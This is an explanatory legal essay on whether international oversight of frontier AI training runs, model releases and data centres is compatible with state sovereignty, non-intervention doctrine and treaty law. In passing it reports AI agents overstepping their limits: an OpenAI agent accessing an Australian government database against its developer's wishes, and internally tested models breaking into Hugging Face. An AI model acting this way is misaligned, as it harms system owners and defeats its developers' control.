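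The judges found by eleven votes to three that the three governments were obliged to appoint their members, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of the first phase. The governments still refused. In July 1950, the Court advised in a second opinion that the UN Secretary-General could not make up for the missing members by appointing only the neutral one, and the procedure collapsed. So a state can lose the argument about domestic jurisdiction and still block a procedure that needs its participation. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if a panel on disputed inspections could not sit without the home state's nominee.

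### Two readings of "intervene"

Even where a matter is domestic, Article 2(7) forbids the UN only to intervene in it. Hersch Lauterpacht, a British international lawyer and later a judge of the International Court of Justice, read "intervene" in its older diplomatic sense of dictatorial interference, meaning a peremptory demand backed by enforcement or the threat of it. On this reading, the UN may discuss and study a country's domestic affairs, hold an inquiry and make recommendations, even to a named state. In *International Law and Human Rights* (1950), he allowed a possible exception for a recommendation that might lead to coercion if the state disregarded it.

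Lauterpacht accepted that the paragraph had little effect on his reading. The General Assembly normally cannot issue binding decisions to states, so it could hardly ever intervene. The Security Council can issue them, but generally does so over threats to the peace, which are not domestic matters. He suggested that the paragraph's remaining purpose was probably to stop the UN from legislating on subjects such as tariffs and immigration.

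Kelsen belonged to the opposing school, which took "intervene" to mean interference of any kind. The Chapter VII exception supports this view, because if only coercive measures counted as intervention, an exception for enforcement would remove most of what the paragraph forbids. Mingashang also cites a 2024 book by the international lawyer Marco Roscini, who holds that intervention by UN organs need not be coercive to be unlawful. But comparison with the League Covenant favours Lauterpacht, because the Covenant expressly barred recommendations on domestic matters and the Charter's drafters did not repeat the bar.

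UN practice also supports his view. The General Assembly has often discussed policies that the governments concerned called domestic, and made recommendations about them, most famously on apartheid. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because under Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice guides interpretation where it establishes the agreement of the parties, and the governments that the Assembly criticised did not agree.

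The disagreement has limited effect on AI because writers on both sides generally accepted that a recommendation to all members about a common problem is not intervention. The Assembly could therefore urge every state to require independent tests of frontier models. Similarly, UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, despite the domestic jurisdiction clause in UNESCO's constitution.

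Lauterpacht would allow a resolution that named Larkfield's home state and called on it to halt the training run, unless coercion was likely to follow. The broader reading would make the resolution unlawful if the run was a domestic matter.

### Who decides what is domestic

Greece proposed at the San Francisco conference that the International Court of Justice decide whether a matter was domestic, but the proposal failed. In practice, each UN organ judges its own competence, often by voting on whether to discuss an item or adopt a resolution. A home state that calls AI a domestic matter can therefore be outvoted in the General Assembly.

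When the United States accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946, it tried to keep the power to decide which matters were domestic. Its acceptance covered disputes with states that had also accepted that jurisdiction, but excluded disputes about essentially domestic matters. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had considered and rejected letting the United States decide which matters those were. Its chairman, Tom Connally of Texas, nevertheless persuaded the full Senate to add the words "as determined by the United States of America".

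*Connally Reservation Revisited and Hopefully Contained* argues that the exclusion would have changed nothing without those words, because the Court would have decided for itself whether a dispute was domestic. The words let the United States end a case by declaring its subject domestic.

The United States tried to invoke its reservation for matters it deemed domestic when Switzerland sued over shares in an American company. The United States had seized the shares during the war, and a Swiss company, Interhandel, claimed them. In 1959 the Court dismissed the case because Interhandel had not exhausted its remedies in American courts. Lauterpacht (1959) argued in his *Interhandel* dissent that a state which decides for itself whether it is bound has accepted no obligation, and that the reservation made the entire American acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction void.

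One of the International Court of Justice (1984) opinions in Nicaragua's case against the United States also questioned whether the US acceptance was valid. The United States had not invoked the reservation, so the Court did not have to settle the question. In 1985, the United States announced that it was withdrawing its acceptance altogether.

Such a reservation can also work against the state that makes it. France had a similar one, and when it sued Norway over unpaid loans, Norway invoked the French reservation and won in 1957. In an AI treaty, a clause like Connally's would let the United States exclude inspectors from an American data centre by calling the training there domestic. China could do the same for its own developers, so the treaty would give neither country much assurance about the other.

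### Treaties and effects in four cases

The two main arguments for taking frontier AI out of domestic jurisdiction are that a treaty or another rule of international law covers it and that it affects other countries. The 1923 opinion supports the treaty argument but counts against the effects argument, since the judges accepted that a matter could closely concern other states and still be domestic. They also warned that without Article 15(8), a country's internal affairs could have come before the League as soon as they appeared to affect another country.

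The sovereignty objection is strongest for Larkfield's training run if the model stays inside the company. No widely ratified treaty limits the size of training runs or obliges states to report them. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, largely excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use (Article 3(3)), unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The run also has little effect abroad at this stage, and other states mainly fear possible later events, such as theft of the model. If the home state joined a treaty on training, the run would become an international matter, but only between the parties to that treaty.

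The effects argument is much stronger if Larkfield publishes the model weights, because people anywhere can copy them and the company cannot recall them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 might also cover some releases. Article III bars a party from assisting another state in any way to make biological weapons. If there was good evidence that the weights would give such help, another party could argue that a government that knowingly permitted the release had broken this duty. The argument might well fail, since the developer, not the government, would have provided the help. But if it was plausible enough to meet the 1923 test, the dispute would be about a treaty and no longer essentially domestic. The convention would be irrelevant to a model without dangerous biological capabilities.

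An agent that reaches foreign networks is the clearest international case. The database that an OpenAI agent accessed belonged to the Australian government, and Australia and the United States are both parties to the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Each must criminalize intentional access to a computer system without right (Article 2) and help other parties with investigations (Article 25). It is doubtful whether access is "intentional" when an agent acts against its developer's wishes. But as in the Peace Treaties case, this is a question of treaty interpretation, so the United States could not dismiss it as a domestic matter. The convention covers the break-in and the investigation. It does not make the agent's training an international matter, although the customary duty to prevent cross-border harm might apply to the precautions that the home state required.

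Siting a data centre is mostly a matter of local planning and electricity supply, but a treaty can cover part of the project. The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires its parties to notify and consult their neighbours about listed projects that are likely to cause significant environmental harm across a border. The list, in Appendix I, includes thermal power stations with a heat output of at least 300 megawatts but not data centres. If Larkfield built a gas plant of that size next to a data centre near the border, its home state might have to consult the neighbour about the plant, but the number of chips in the data centre would still be a domestic matter.

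The effects argument is too broad, because if effects abroad were enough, almost nothing would be domestic and Article 2(7) would have hardly any purpose. The data centre's power demand could raise electricity prices in a neighbouring country, and its emissions would add to global warming, but a steelworks can have the same effects. Model weights cross borders, but so do textbooks. American interest rates change what poor countries pay on their debts, and farm subsidies in rich countries can lower the prices that foreign farmers receive.

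Small states could lose a lot under such a rule. In 2000 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mainly rich countries, listed Barbados among 35 tax havens, partly out of concern that their laws drew revenue away from other countries. Barbados defended its right to set its own taxes. An effects rule would have weakened that defence, and powerful states would be best placed to use the rule.

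Supporters of the effects argument could limit it to serious and foreseeable harm, which would exclude interest rates and most data centres but include an AI agent that disables a foreign hospital. The argument would then largely repeat the customary duty to prevent cross-border harm. Because that duty is already part of international law, a state that relied on it would meet the 1923 test without a separate rule about effects. The state would still have to show that the duty covers the activity. That would be hardest for a training run that has not yet harmed anyone, because experts disagree about how likely serious harm is.

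## Non-intervention and coercion

Even if Larkfield's training run is a domestic matter, other governments may still try to change it, because the customary rule of non-intervention forbids coercion but not milder pressure. Whether oversight amounts to intervention depends on what a coalition of states demands from Larkfield's home state and how it presses those demands.

### Nicaragua v. United States

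The leading judgment on the non-intervention rule arose from the American campaign against Nicaragua's Sandinista government in the 1980s. The United States armed and trained rebels known as the contras and had mines laid in Nicaraguan ports. It also ended economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and imposed a general trade embargo on 1 May 1985.

In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice identified two elements of unlawful intervention (paragraph 205). The intervention must concern a matter that a sovereign state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy. It must also use coercion, which the Court called "the very essence" of prohibited intervention. The Court found that American support for the contras met both conditions and was a clear breach (paragraph 242).

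Nicaragua argued that the economic measures, taken together, also broke the customary rule against intervention, though its counsel admitted that some of them were lawful on their own. The Court answered in a single sentence, without giving reasons, that it could not regard the measures as a breach of that rule (paragraph 245). The judgment could mean that this embargo was too weak to count as coercion, or that no embargo can.

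The Court still held the embargo unlawful, because it violated a treaty of friendship and commerce that the United States had signed with Nicaragua in 1956. Without a legal obligation of this kind, a state need not keep up particular trade relations for longer than it sees fit (paragraph 276). The treaty allowed measures necessary to protect essential security interests, but the Court was not persuaded that the embargo was necessary.

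The judgment favours home states on the question of free choice. The United States had complained that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive, and the Court replied that only rules a state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise", can limit its armaments (paragraph 269). Computing clusters are not armaments, but it would be odd if international law gave states free choice over their weapons and not over their computing clusters. Unless the home state already has a relevant obligation, it may decide how large a training run to allow and whether to join a treaty on the subject.

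A political pledge does not change this. The US Congress had accused Nicaragua of breaking a promise of free elections made to the Organization of American States. The Court found that Nicaragua had made no legally binding promise, and added that even if it had, the organisation would have been the one to monitor it, not the United States (paragraphs 261–262). The same reasoning would apply if a home state endorsed the framework that Guterres proposed.

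### The dispute over coercion

The General Assembly's Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970 is stricter about economic pressure than the judgment. It bars states from using "economic, political or any other type of measures to coerce another State" into subordinating its sovereign rights. Economic pressure can therefore be unlawful, but only if it coerces, and the Declaration does not define coercion. States adopted the Declaration by consensus as a statement of legal principles, and the Court relied on it as evidence of customary law. The United States had voted for a similar declaration in 1965 but called it a statement of political intention, not law. It made no such reservation about non-intervention in 1970.

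Governments have never agreed on a definition of coercion. Developing countries have long promoted General Assembly resolutions against economic pressure, while Western states have generally opposed them and continued to impose sanctions. The same split appeared at the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1969. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force. States that wanted the article to cover economic pressure as well secured only a separate declaration condemning it. *On Coercion in International Law* (2019) found that neither judges nor scholars had developed a definition, and Budzianowska describes the case law as inconsistent in its reasoning and application.

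Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer and an editor of the next Tallinn Manual (an expert guide to the law on cyber operations), thinks that states can coerce one another in two ways. The first, which he calls extortion, is making a demand and threatening or inflicting harm to get it. The second, which he calls control, is taking a decision away from the other state, for example by hacking an election count, and it doesn't require a demand. Neither has to succeed to count as coercion, because otherwise a state that resisted a threat would lose its right to complain of it.

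The hard question about extortion is how bad the threatened harm must be. Milanovic sets out three possible thresholds, which give different answers for a coalition that cuts off all advanced chips until a state joins an AI treaty:

| What counts as coercion | When economic pressure counts | The chip ban |
|---|---|---|
| Force, threats of force, support for armed rebels, and anything else states specifically agree on | Never, while states disagree about it | Not intervention |
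| Any threatened or actual violation of the target's rights | When it breaks a trade treaty or another obligation | Intervention only if it breaks one |
| Severe harm, even by otherwise lawful means | When the damage is grave enough | Probably intervention if the target depends on imported chips |

Milanovic would count severe harm as coercion. He compares it to blackmail. It is legal to reveal an affair and legal to ask for money, but in many countries it is a crime to demand money by threatening to reveal the affair. The main objection is that states bargain this way all the time. They threaten to withhold aid, visas or membership of an alliance, and a vague test of severity could make much ordinary diplomacy unlawful. Milanovic replies that the threshold should be high. That would protect most bargaining, but governments would have to guess whether the test covers the cases that matter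 most, such as a chip ban.

Some governments have moved towards his position. Germany's test is whether outside conduct has manifestly bent a state's will. When the European Commission proposed what became the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023, it described trade restrictions as unlawful coercion if they pass a certain threshold and aim to make the target do something it has no international duty to do. Under that definition, the EU could hardly claim that a severe trade ban designed to make another state sign an AI treaty was automatically lawful. But Western states have long imposed sanctions and maintained that they are lawful, which is strong evidence against a general customary ban on economic pressure. For now, the narrower reading has more support in practice, and the case for the broader one rests mainly on principle.

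A few lawyers disagree with the Court and argue from the drafting history of the non-intervention rule that coercion was never its essence. If they are right, much milder pressure could be unlawful, and the sovereignty objection would be considerably stronger.

Whether pressure on a state counts as intervention depends partly on what is demanded. In 2017 Saudi Arabia and its allies cut off trade and flights to Qatar and presented 13 demands. Some concerned matters that Qatar was free to decide for itself, such as whether to host a Turkish military base or keep the Al Jazeera television network. The demand to stop supporting terrorist groups was different, if Qatar was in fact supporting them, because international law already prohibited that support. Milanovic argues that pressure to make a state obey existing law is not intervention, however coercive, although it may break other rules, such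 as those on trade or human rights.

This distinction is attractive, but it gives the accusing state a lot of discretion. A government that imposes sanctions usually believes, or at least claims, that its target is breaking the law, and often no court will decide whether it is right. Milanovic accepts this and says that the state applying the pressure bears the risk of being wrong. A coalition would have a stronger legal case for demanding that Larkfield's home state investigate a hospital break-in under a treaty that state had signed than for demanding a cap on training runs.

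### Making rules and enforcing them abroad

The customary rule of non-intervention protects states, so it does not cover a country's regulation of companies that sell in its market unless the regulation is an indirect way of coercing the companies' home government. But a state may still exceed its authority by regulating conduct abroad. The usual starting point for that question is the Lotus case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927.

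On 2 August 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch and later convicted him. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting it to try him. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

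The judgment treats making rules and enforcing them very differently. A state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without a rule that permits it, so Turkish police could not have arrested the officer in Marseille. But states have wide freedom to apply their laws and courts to events elsewhere, unless a specific rule forbids it. The ban on foreign enforcement is still firm law. The freedom to legislate is more controversial, and many lawyers now require a real connection between the state and what it regulates. (States also later agreed by treaty that, after a collision on the high seas, only the ship's flag state or the accused's own state may prosecute.)

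Selling a model to a country's residents is a real connection to that country. The EU can therefore require tests of models sold in Europe, even if the developer runs them in California. But it cannot send officials to search the developer's offices there unless the United States agrees.

An earlier dispute over airlines tested how far a state can extend its rules abroad by making them a condition of access to its market. From 2012 the EU's emissions trading scheme was to cover flights to and from European airports, including the part of the journey over other countries and the ocean. American airlines sued, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the scheme respected other states' sovereignty because it applied only to aircraft that used European airports. Other governments had no reason to treat a ruling by the EU's own court as final. The US Congress authorised the government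 to forbid American airlines from complying, China and India also resisted, and the EU suspended the scheme for flights to and from countries outside Europe.

The United States also regulates foreign companies. Its foreign direct product rule requires licences for certain chips made abroad with American technology, even when a foreign company ships them between two other countries. Those shipments are arguably less connected to the United States than a model on sale in Paris is to Europe. That makes it hard for Washington to argue that a rule violates sovereignty merely because it affects work abroad.

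### The EU AI Act and American developers

The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models placed on the European market, wherever the developer is based (Article 2). A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it (Article 54), which gives regulators a contact on their own territory. All covered developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data (Article 53). Developers whose models pose a systemic risk must also test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity (Article 55).

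The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they included leading developers. By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

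If a developer's answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code (Article 92). It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in Europe (Article 93). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

Suppose that Larkfield is American and earns €10 billion a year, of which €1 billion comes from the EU. The largest fine would be €300 million, or 30% of its European revenue. The Commission could collect the fine from Larkfield's European assets and customers, but American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties. Larkfield could also leave the European market and lose €1 billion a year in revenue, but the Act would not stop it from training and selling the same model in the United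 States.

The Act is weakest on models that stay inside the company, which is also where the sovereignty objection is strongest. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were in internal testing. The gap is partial, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for systemic risk (Article 52), which can happen before training ends. But if Larkfield never meant to offer its model in Europe, the Commission would have little power over the training run.

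In practice the companies have cooperated to some extent. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their security incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

The United States government was hostile to European technology rules well before enforcement began. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. A White House memorandum that month described foreign taxes and regulations on these companies as violations of American sovereignty. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to raise tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations and to limit exports of American chips to them. Before the G7 summit in June 2026, he threatened a 100 per cent tariff on French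 wine over France's digital tax, as Medias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA* reported.

In Milanovic's terms, these threats look more like coercion than the AI Act does. The Act requires nothing of the American government, whereas under the threats, other governments must change their own taxes and laws or face a penalty. It is doubtful that the penalty is severe enough to be coercive in the case of wine, and less doubtful in the case of chips. On the narrowest view of coercion, neither side has intervened. As long as the Act regulates what Europeans can buy, it also fits Kratsios's advice to the Security Council that governments should legislate for their own people.

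The American complaint is stronger as a practical objection than as a legal one. Developers usually train one model for all their markets, so a European requirement can change the model Americans get, and American voters have no say in it. Small countries have long had the same problem, since they often take products designed to American or European rules.

### Criticism and market access

A coalition that wanted to bring a reluctant home state into an AI agreement could lawfully start with public criticism. It could publish tests of Larkfield's models or call on the government to stop the run. Persuasion without a threat of harm is not coercion, even when it concerns a purely domestic matter.

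In a note for the *Harvard International Law Journal*, Wu argues that "paternalistic interference", which claims to help its target and involves no force, often hides self-interest and deserves stricter legal scrutiny. Leading AI states could well use safety as a reason to keep newcomers out. But Wu is arguing for a change in the conventional doctrine, which gives states wide latitude to apply political and economic pressure.

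Closing the market is lawful in some forms and disputed in others. In November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron called for AI to be audited and certified in advance, roughly as toys are, according to Focus' *ШІ потрібно перевіряти, як іграшки*. Toys that fail European safety rules cannot lawfully be sold in the EU, so under this model developers would have to meet accepted principles before selling there. Such a condition would be lawful in principle, for the same reasons as the AI Act, if it did not discriminate against foreign companies. Larkfield could meet it whatever its government thought of international oversight.

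A ban on every model from a state outside the agreement, like the import ban proposed for the International AI Organization, would be harder to defend because it would really target the government rather than the developer. Under *Nicaragua*, such a ban probably would not break the customary rule against intervention, but someone who counts severe harm as coercion could disagree if the target state's economy depended largely on exports.

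Trade law would be the more immediate obstacle. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally may not ban one another's goods, with exceptions for purposes such as health, conservation and security. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that the aim was legitimate but that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others. The United States then agreed to accept programmes comparable in effectiveness to its own, and in 2001 it won when Malaysia challenged the revised ban.

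An AI coalition could follow that example if it negotiated with everyone and accepted equally effective national systems from states that never joined. A rule that only members may sell would be much more vulnerable to challenge. The precedent is also imperfect because it relied on the exception for conservation, whereas a coalition would need to rely on health, public order or security. Online access to a model is probably a service, and a state's duties on services depend partly on which sectors it has agreed to open. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses can often block the result by appealing.

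### Denying chips and technology

Denying chips to another state is probably lawful under customary international law, though this is disputed, and it may breach a treaty. Under *Nicaragua*, a state may stop selling to another unless it has a legal obligation to continue. Governments already restrict access to AI. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, and the company took the models offline to comply, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron called this reaction "strictly nationalist", although he welcomed the recognition that such models could be dangerous. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in December that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the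 past year, as reported in Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026).

The American order was not an attempt to make other countries change their laws, so it was not extortion in Milanovic's sense. The G7 then discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the models, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. If a country had to change its own AI policy to be trusted, the scheme would come closer to the chip ban described earlier. Offering something new would still differ from taking away what a country already relies on, though a country without alternatives might not feel the difference.

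WTO rules restrict export bans as well as import bans. China brought a complaint against American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO. In a 2019 case between Russia and Ukraine, however, a WTO panel held that panels can review whether the conditions of the security exception are met. A coalition would find it easier to invoke that exception for chips that could train dangerous models than for a general embargo. Its members would also have to check their bilateral treaties. Japan and the Netherlands, for example, which make much of the world's chip-making equipment, would each have to consider their treaty of friendship and commerce with the United States before cutting off American customers.

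### Sabotage and force

Cyber sabotage of Larkfield's cluster would ordinarily be unlawful. If a coalition disabled the cluster to stop a run that the home state was entitled to permit, it would coerce that state by depriving it of control over the decision. The sabotage would probably also violate the home state's sovereignty, although Britain holds that sovereignty is a principle, not a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. If the sabotage destroyed equipment on a large scale, it could amount to a use of force. The Stuxnet malware, which wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2010, is the usual example of a cyber operation that may have been a use of force.

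A coalition might have two excuses. One is countermeasures, which let the victim of an unlawful act take measures that would otherwise be unlawful to make the wrongdoer comply, provided they are proportionate and do not involve force. Refusing to join a treaty is not an unlawful act, so it could not justify countermeasures. If the home state had broken some other duty, the injured country might be able to justify them, but its allies would have a weaker case. The Court held in *Nicaragua* that the acts alleged against Nicaragua could have justified proportionate countermeasures only by their victims, not by the United States as a third state (paragraph 249). Lawyers still dispute whether third states may take peaceful countermeasures over breaches of duties owed to everyone.

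The other excuse is necessity, which requires a grave and imminent peril and no other way to avert it. A government convinced that the training run would produce an uncontrollable system might claim both excuses. It would struggle to prove that the danger was imminent while experts disagree about whether it exists.

Bombing a data centre would be unlawful unless the Security Council authorised it or the attacker was acting in self-defence. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat of force as well as its use, so a coalition could not lawfully threaten an air strike to make a government sign a treaty. A treaty signed under such a threat would be void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. MIRI's draft treaty would nevertheless allow attacks on states that never joined.

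The closest precedent is Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981. Israel argued that it was defending itself against a future bomb, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Supporters of preventive strikes sometimes reply that later discoveries about Iraq's weapons programme justified Israel's fears. Even so, a nuclear bomb is a known weapon, whereas a state that attacked a data centre would be acting on a much less certain prediction about what the finished model could do.

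## Consent, withdrawal and the Security Council

A home state that agrees to oversight by treaty gives up most of its objection on sovereignty grounds, because nobody has forced its decision and the treaty makes the subject an international matter between the parties. But inspectors may do only what the state agreed to, and only for as long as the agreement lasts.

### The Wimbledon case

On 21 March 1921 the *Wimbledon*, an English steamship chartered by a French company, arrived at Germany's Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany was neutral in the war between Poland and Russia and had banned such cargoes, so the canal's director turned the ship away. The ship took the longer route through the Danish straits and lost 13 days. Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued, because Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles obliged Germany to keep the canal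 open to ships of every nation at peace with it.

In the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), Germany argued that the right to act as a neutral was an essential part of its sovereignty, which it could not renounce in advance. The judges refused to treat any treaty as an abandonment of sovereignty. They said that a treaty restricts how a state uses its sovereign rights, but that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". *Law of Treaties* (1952), a report to the UN's International Law Commission, repeated that sentence as a general rule.

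The argument explains why a state may bind itself, but not why it stays bound after it changes its mind. *Clinching the Concept of Sovereignty* describes the ruling as a way of getting round the tension between sovereignty and binding rules. The missing step is the principle that states must keep their treaties, now in Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Without that principle, other governments would have little reason to rely on a government's signature, and that government would have less to bargain with.

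Germany also wanted the canal clause read as narrowly as possible. The judges accepted that a limit on sovereignty justifies a narrow reading when the text leaves room for doubt, but not when the words are plain. Schücking (1923), the German judge in the case, dissented partly because he thought such a right over foreign territory should limit sovereignty as little as possible. The International Court of Justice moved further from his view in 2009, when it said in a case about navigation on the San Juan River that courts should not start by presuming a narrow reading. An AI treaty would still benefit from precise drafting. If it admitted inspectors to "training facilities", Larkfield's home state could argue that the words covered the data centre but not the office where engineers design the training run.

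### Consent under pressure

The *Wimbledon* judges enforced a treaty that Germany had signed under threat of renewed war. A modern court could not do that if the threat was unlawful, because Article 52 of the Vienna Convention would make the treaty void. But the court would want proof of the threat. In 1972 Iceland suggested that it had made a fisheries agreement with Britain under pressure from the Royal Navy. The International Court of Justice replied in 1973 that it could not consider so serious a charge without evidence, and went on to hear the case.

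A treaty is generally valid even if a state joined it under economic pressure. If a coalition withheld chips until Larkfield's home state joined an AI agreement, the agreement would probably bind that state, even if withholding the chips was unlawful intervention under the broader view of coercion.

A government that signs a treaty because of a chip ban has arguably not given real consent, but governments sign many agreements, including peace settlements and emergency loans, because the alternative is worse. If economic pressure could void a treaty, a later government could almost always find grounds to void it, and small states would find it harder to hold large ones to their promises. Still, I would not take a signature obtained through a chip ban as evidence that the terms are fair, and a government that signed under that pressure will probably leave as soon as it has another supplier.

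### Powers that grow after ratification

An international body may also acquire powers that a state did not expect when it joined. Under Article 40(4) of the Vienna Convention, an amendment ordinarily does not bind an existing party that has not accepted it, but a treaty can provide otherwise. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, the parties can vote to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it (Article 2(9)). Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

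An AI treaty could use the same division. Its members might need only a vote to lower the threshold for reporting a training run, but fresh ratifications to regulate research papers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty gives its agency more freedom by letting it lower the thresholds itself. A state that ratified the draft would have consented to that procedure, so later reductions would not be intervention. But the state would be accepting decisions that nobody could predict, and a cautious government would want a limit on how far the thresholds could fall.

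Interpretation is harder for states to control. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that the UN has powers its Charter does not list if it needs them to do its work. In the early 1960s France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping forces that they thought the Charter did not authorise. The Court advised in 1962, by nine votes to five, that the costs were legitimate UN expenses, and it presumed that action taken for the UN's stated purposes was within the UN's powers. The objection about consent is quite strong here, because the Charter never mentions peacekeeping. But the Court does recognise limits on implied powers. In 1996 it declined to answer the World Health Organization's question about nuclear weapons because their legality was outside that organisation's field.

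### Limits that states write into their consent

One way a state can accept only part of a treaty is to make a reservation, a statement on signing or joining that excludes or changes the legal effect of some provisions for that state. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention allows a reservation unless the treaty forbids it or it would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

The United States joined the Genocide Convention in 1988 with a reservation requiring its specific consent before any dispute under the convention went to the International Court of Justice. When Yugoslavia sued the United States over the NATO bombing in 1999, the reservation defeated the claim under the convention, and the Court removed the case from its list. A home state could do the same with an AI treaty, accepting the duty to report training runs but not the jurisdiction of the court that would hear complaints. A reservation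 that exempted every run on its own territory would go too far, because it would leave little of the treaty. To avoid arguments over which reservations are acceptable, the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles (Article XXII).

National-security exclusions are more common and, for AI, more worrying. The Council of Europe's AI convention does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests (Article 3(2)), and it excludes national defence entirely (Article 3(4)). States have also negotiated security exclusions into chemical and nuclear inspection. Since armies and intelligence agencies use the same general-purpose models as everyone else, Larkfield's home state could sign a defence contract with the company and then claim the whole training run was a security matter. A narrower clause might exclude particular military applications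 but keep the base model within the treaty.

A third kind of clause limits the organisation's staff. In May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement, after opponents had claimed for years that it would let the WHO impose lockdowns. The text says nothing in it gives the WHO secretariat "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a party's laws or policies. It lists travel bans, vaccination mandates and lockdowns among the measures the secretariat cannot require.

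The clause limits only the secretariat. A government that ratifies the agreement must still carry out its duties on matters such as disease surveillance. An AI treaty could copy this by stating the limit on training in its own text and confining the secretariat to checking compliance. Larkfield's home state would then have to stop an oversized run because it had promised to, without an order from an international official. The clause would be incompatible with proposals to let an international network pause a run at its discretion.

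Even so, such wording may not persuade a government that distrusts the organisation. The United States stopped negotiating on the Pandemic Agreement in January 2025. That July it rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks. WHO members had adopted the amendments by consensus, with the previous American administration taking part. The amendments created a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency" and a committee to help states comply, but gave WHO no power to order a lockdown. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, nevertheless objected that the amendments were vague and threatened national control over health policy.

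Changes to these regulations bind every party that does not reject them in time, in this case within ten months for most states. The United States rejected the amendments, as the rules allow, so it stayed outside them when they took effect in September 2025 for the states that had not objected. Treating silence as acceptance brings in governments that are slow to respond, but a government determined to stay out can still refuse.

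### Leaving a treaty

How easily a state can withdraw its consent depends on how it gave it. If Larkfield's home state had invited foreign experts in, it could ask them to leave. The International Court of Justice held in 2005 that the Democratic Republic of the Congo needed no particular formalities to end its permission for Ugandan troops to be on its territory. A state that consented by treaty has to follow the treaty's exit clause.

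| Treaty | Notice | Reason required | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | Extraordinary events | North Korea, disputed |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Extraordinary events | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | Extraordinary events | United States, 2002 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | None | United States, twice |
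| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | Extraordinary events | None |

If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention generally rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could not do so without every other party's agreement.

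North Korea is also the main test case for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exit clause. Under Article X, a party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and state its reasons. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors asked to see two sites they suspected of holding nuclear waste. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and that only the one remaining day of the notice period had to pass.

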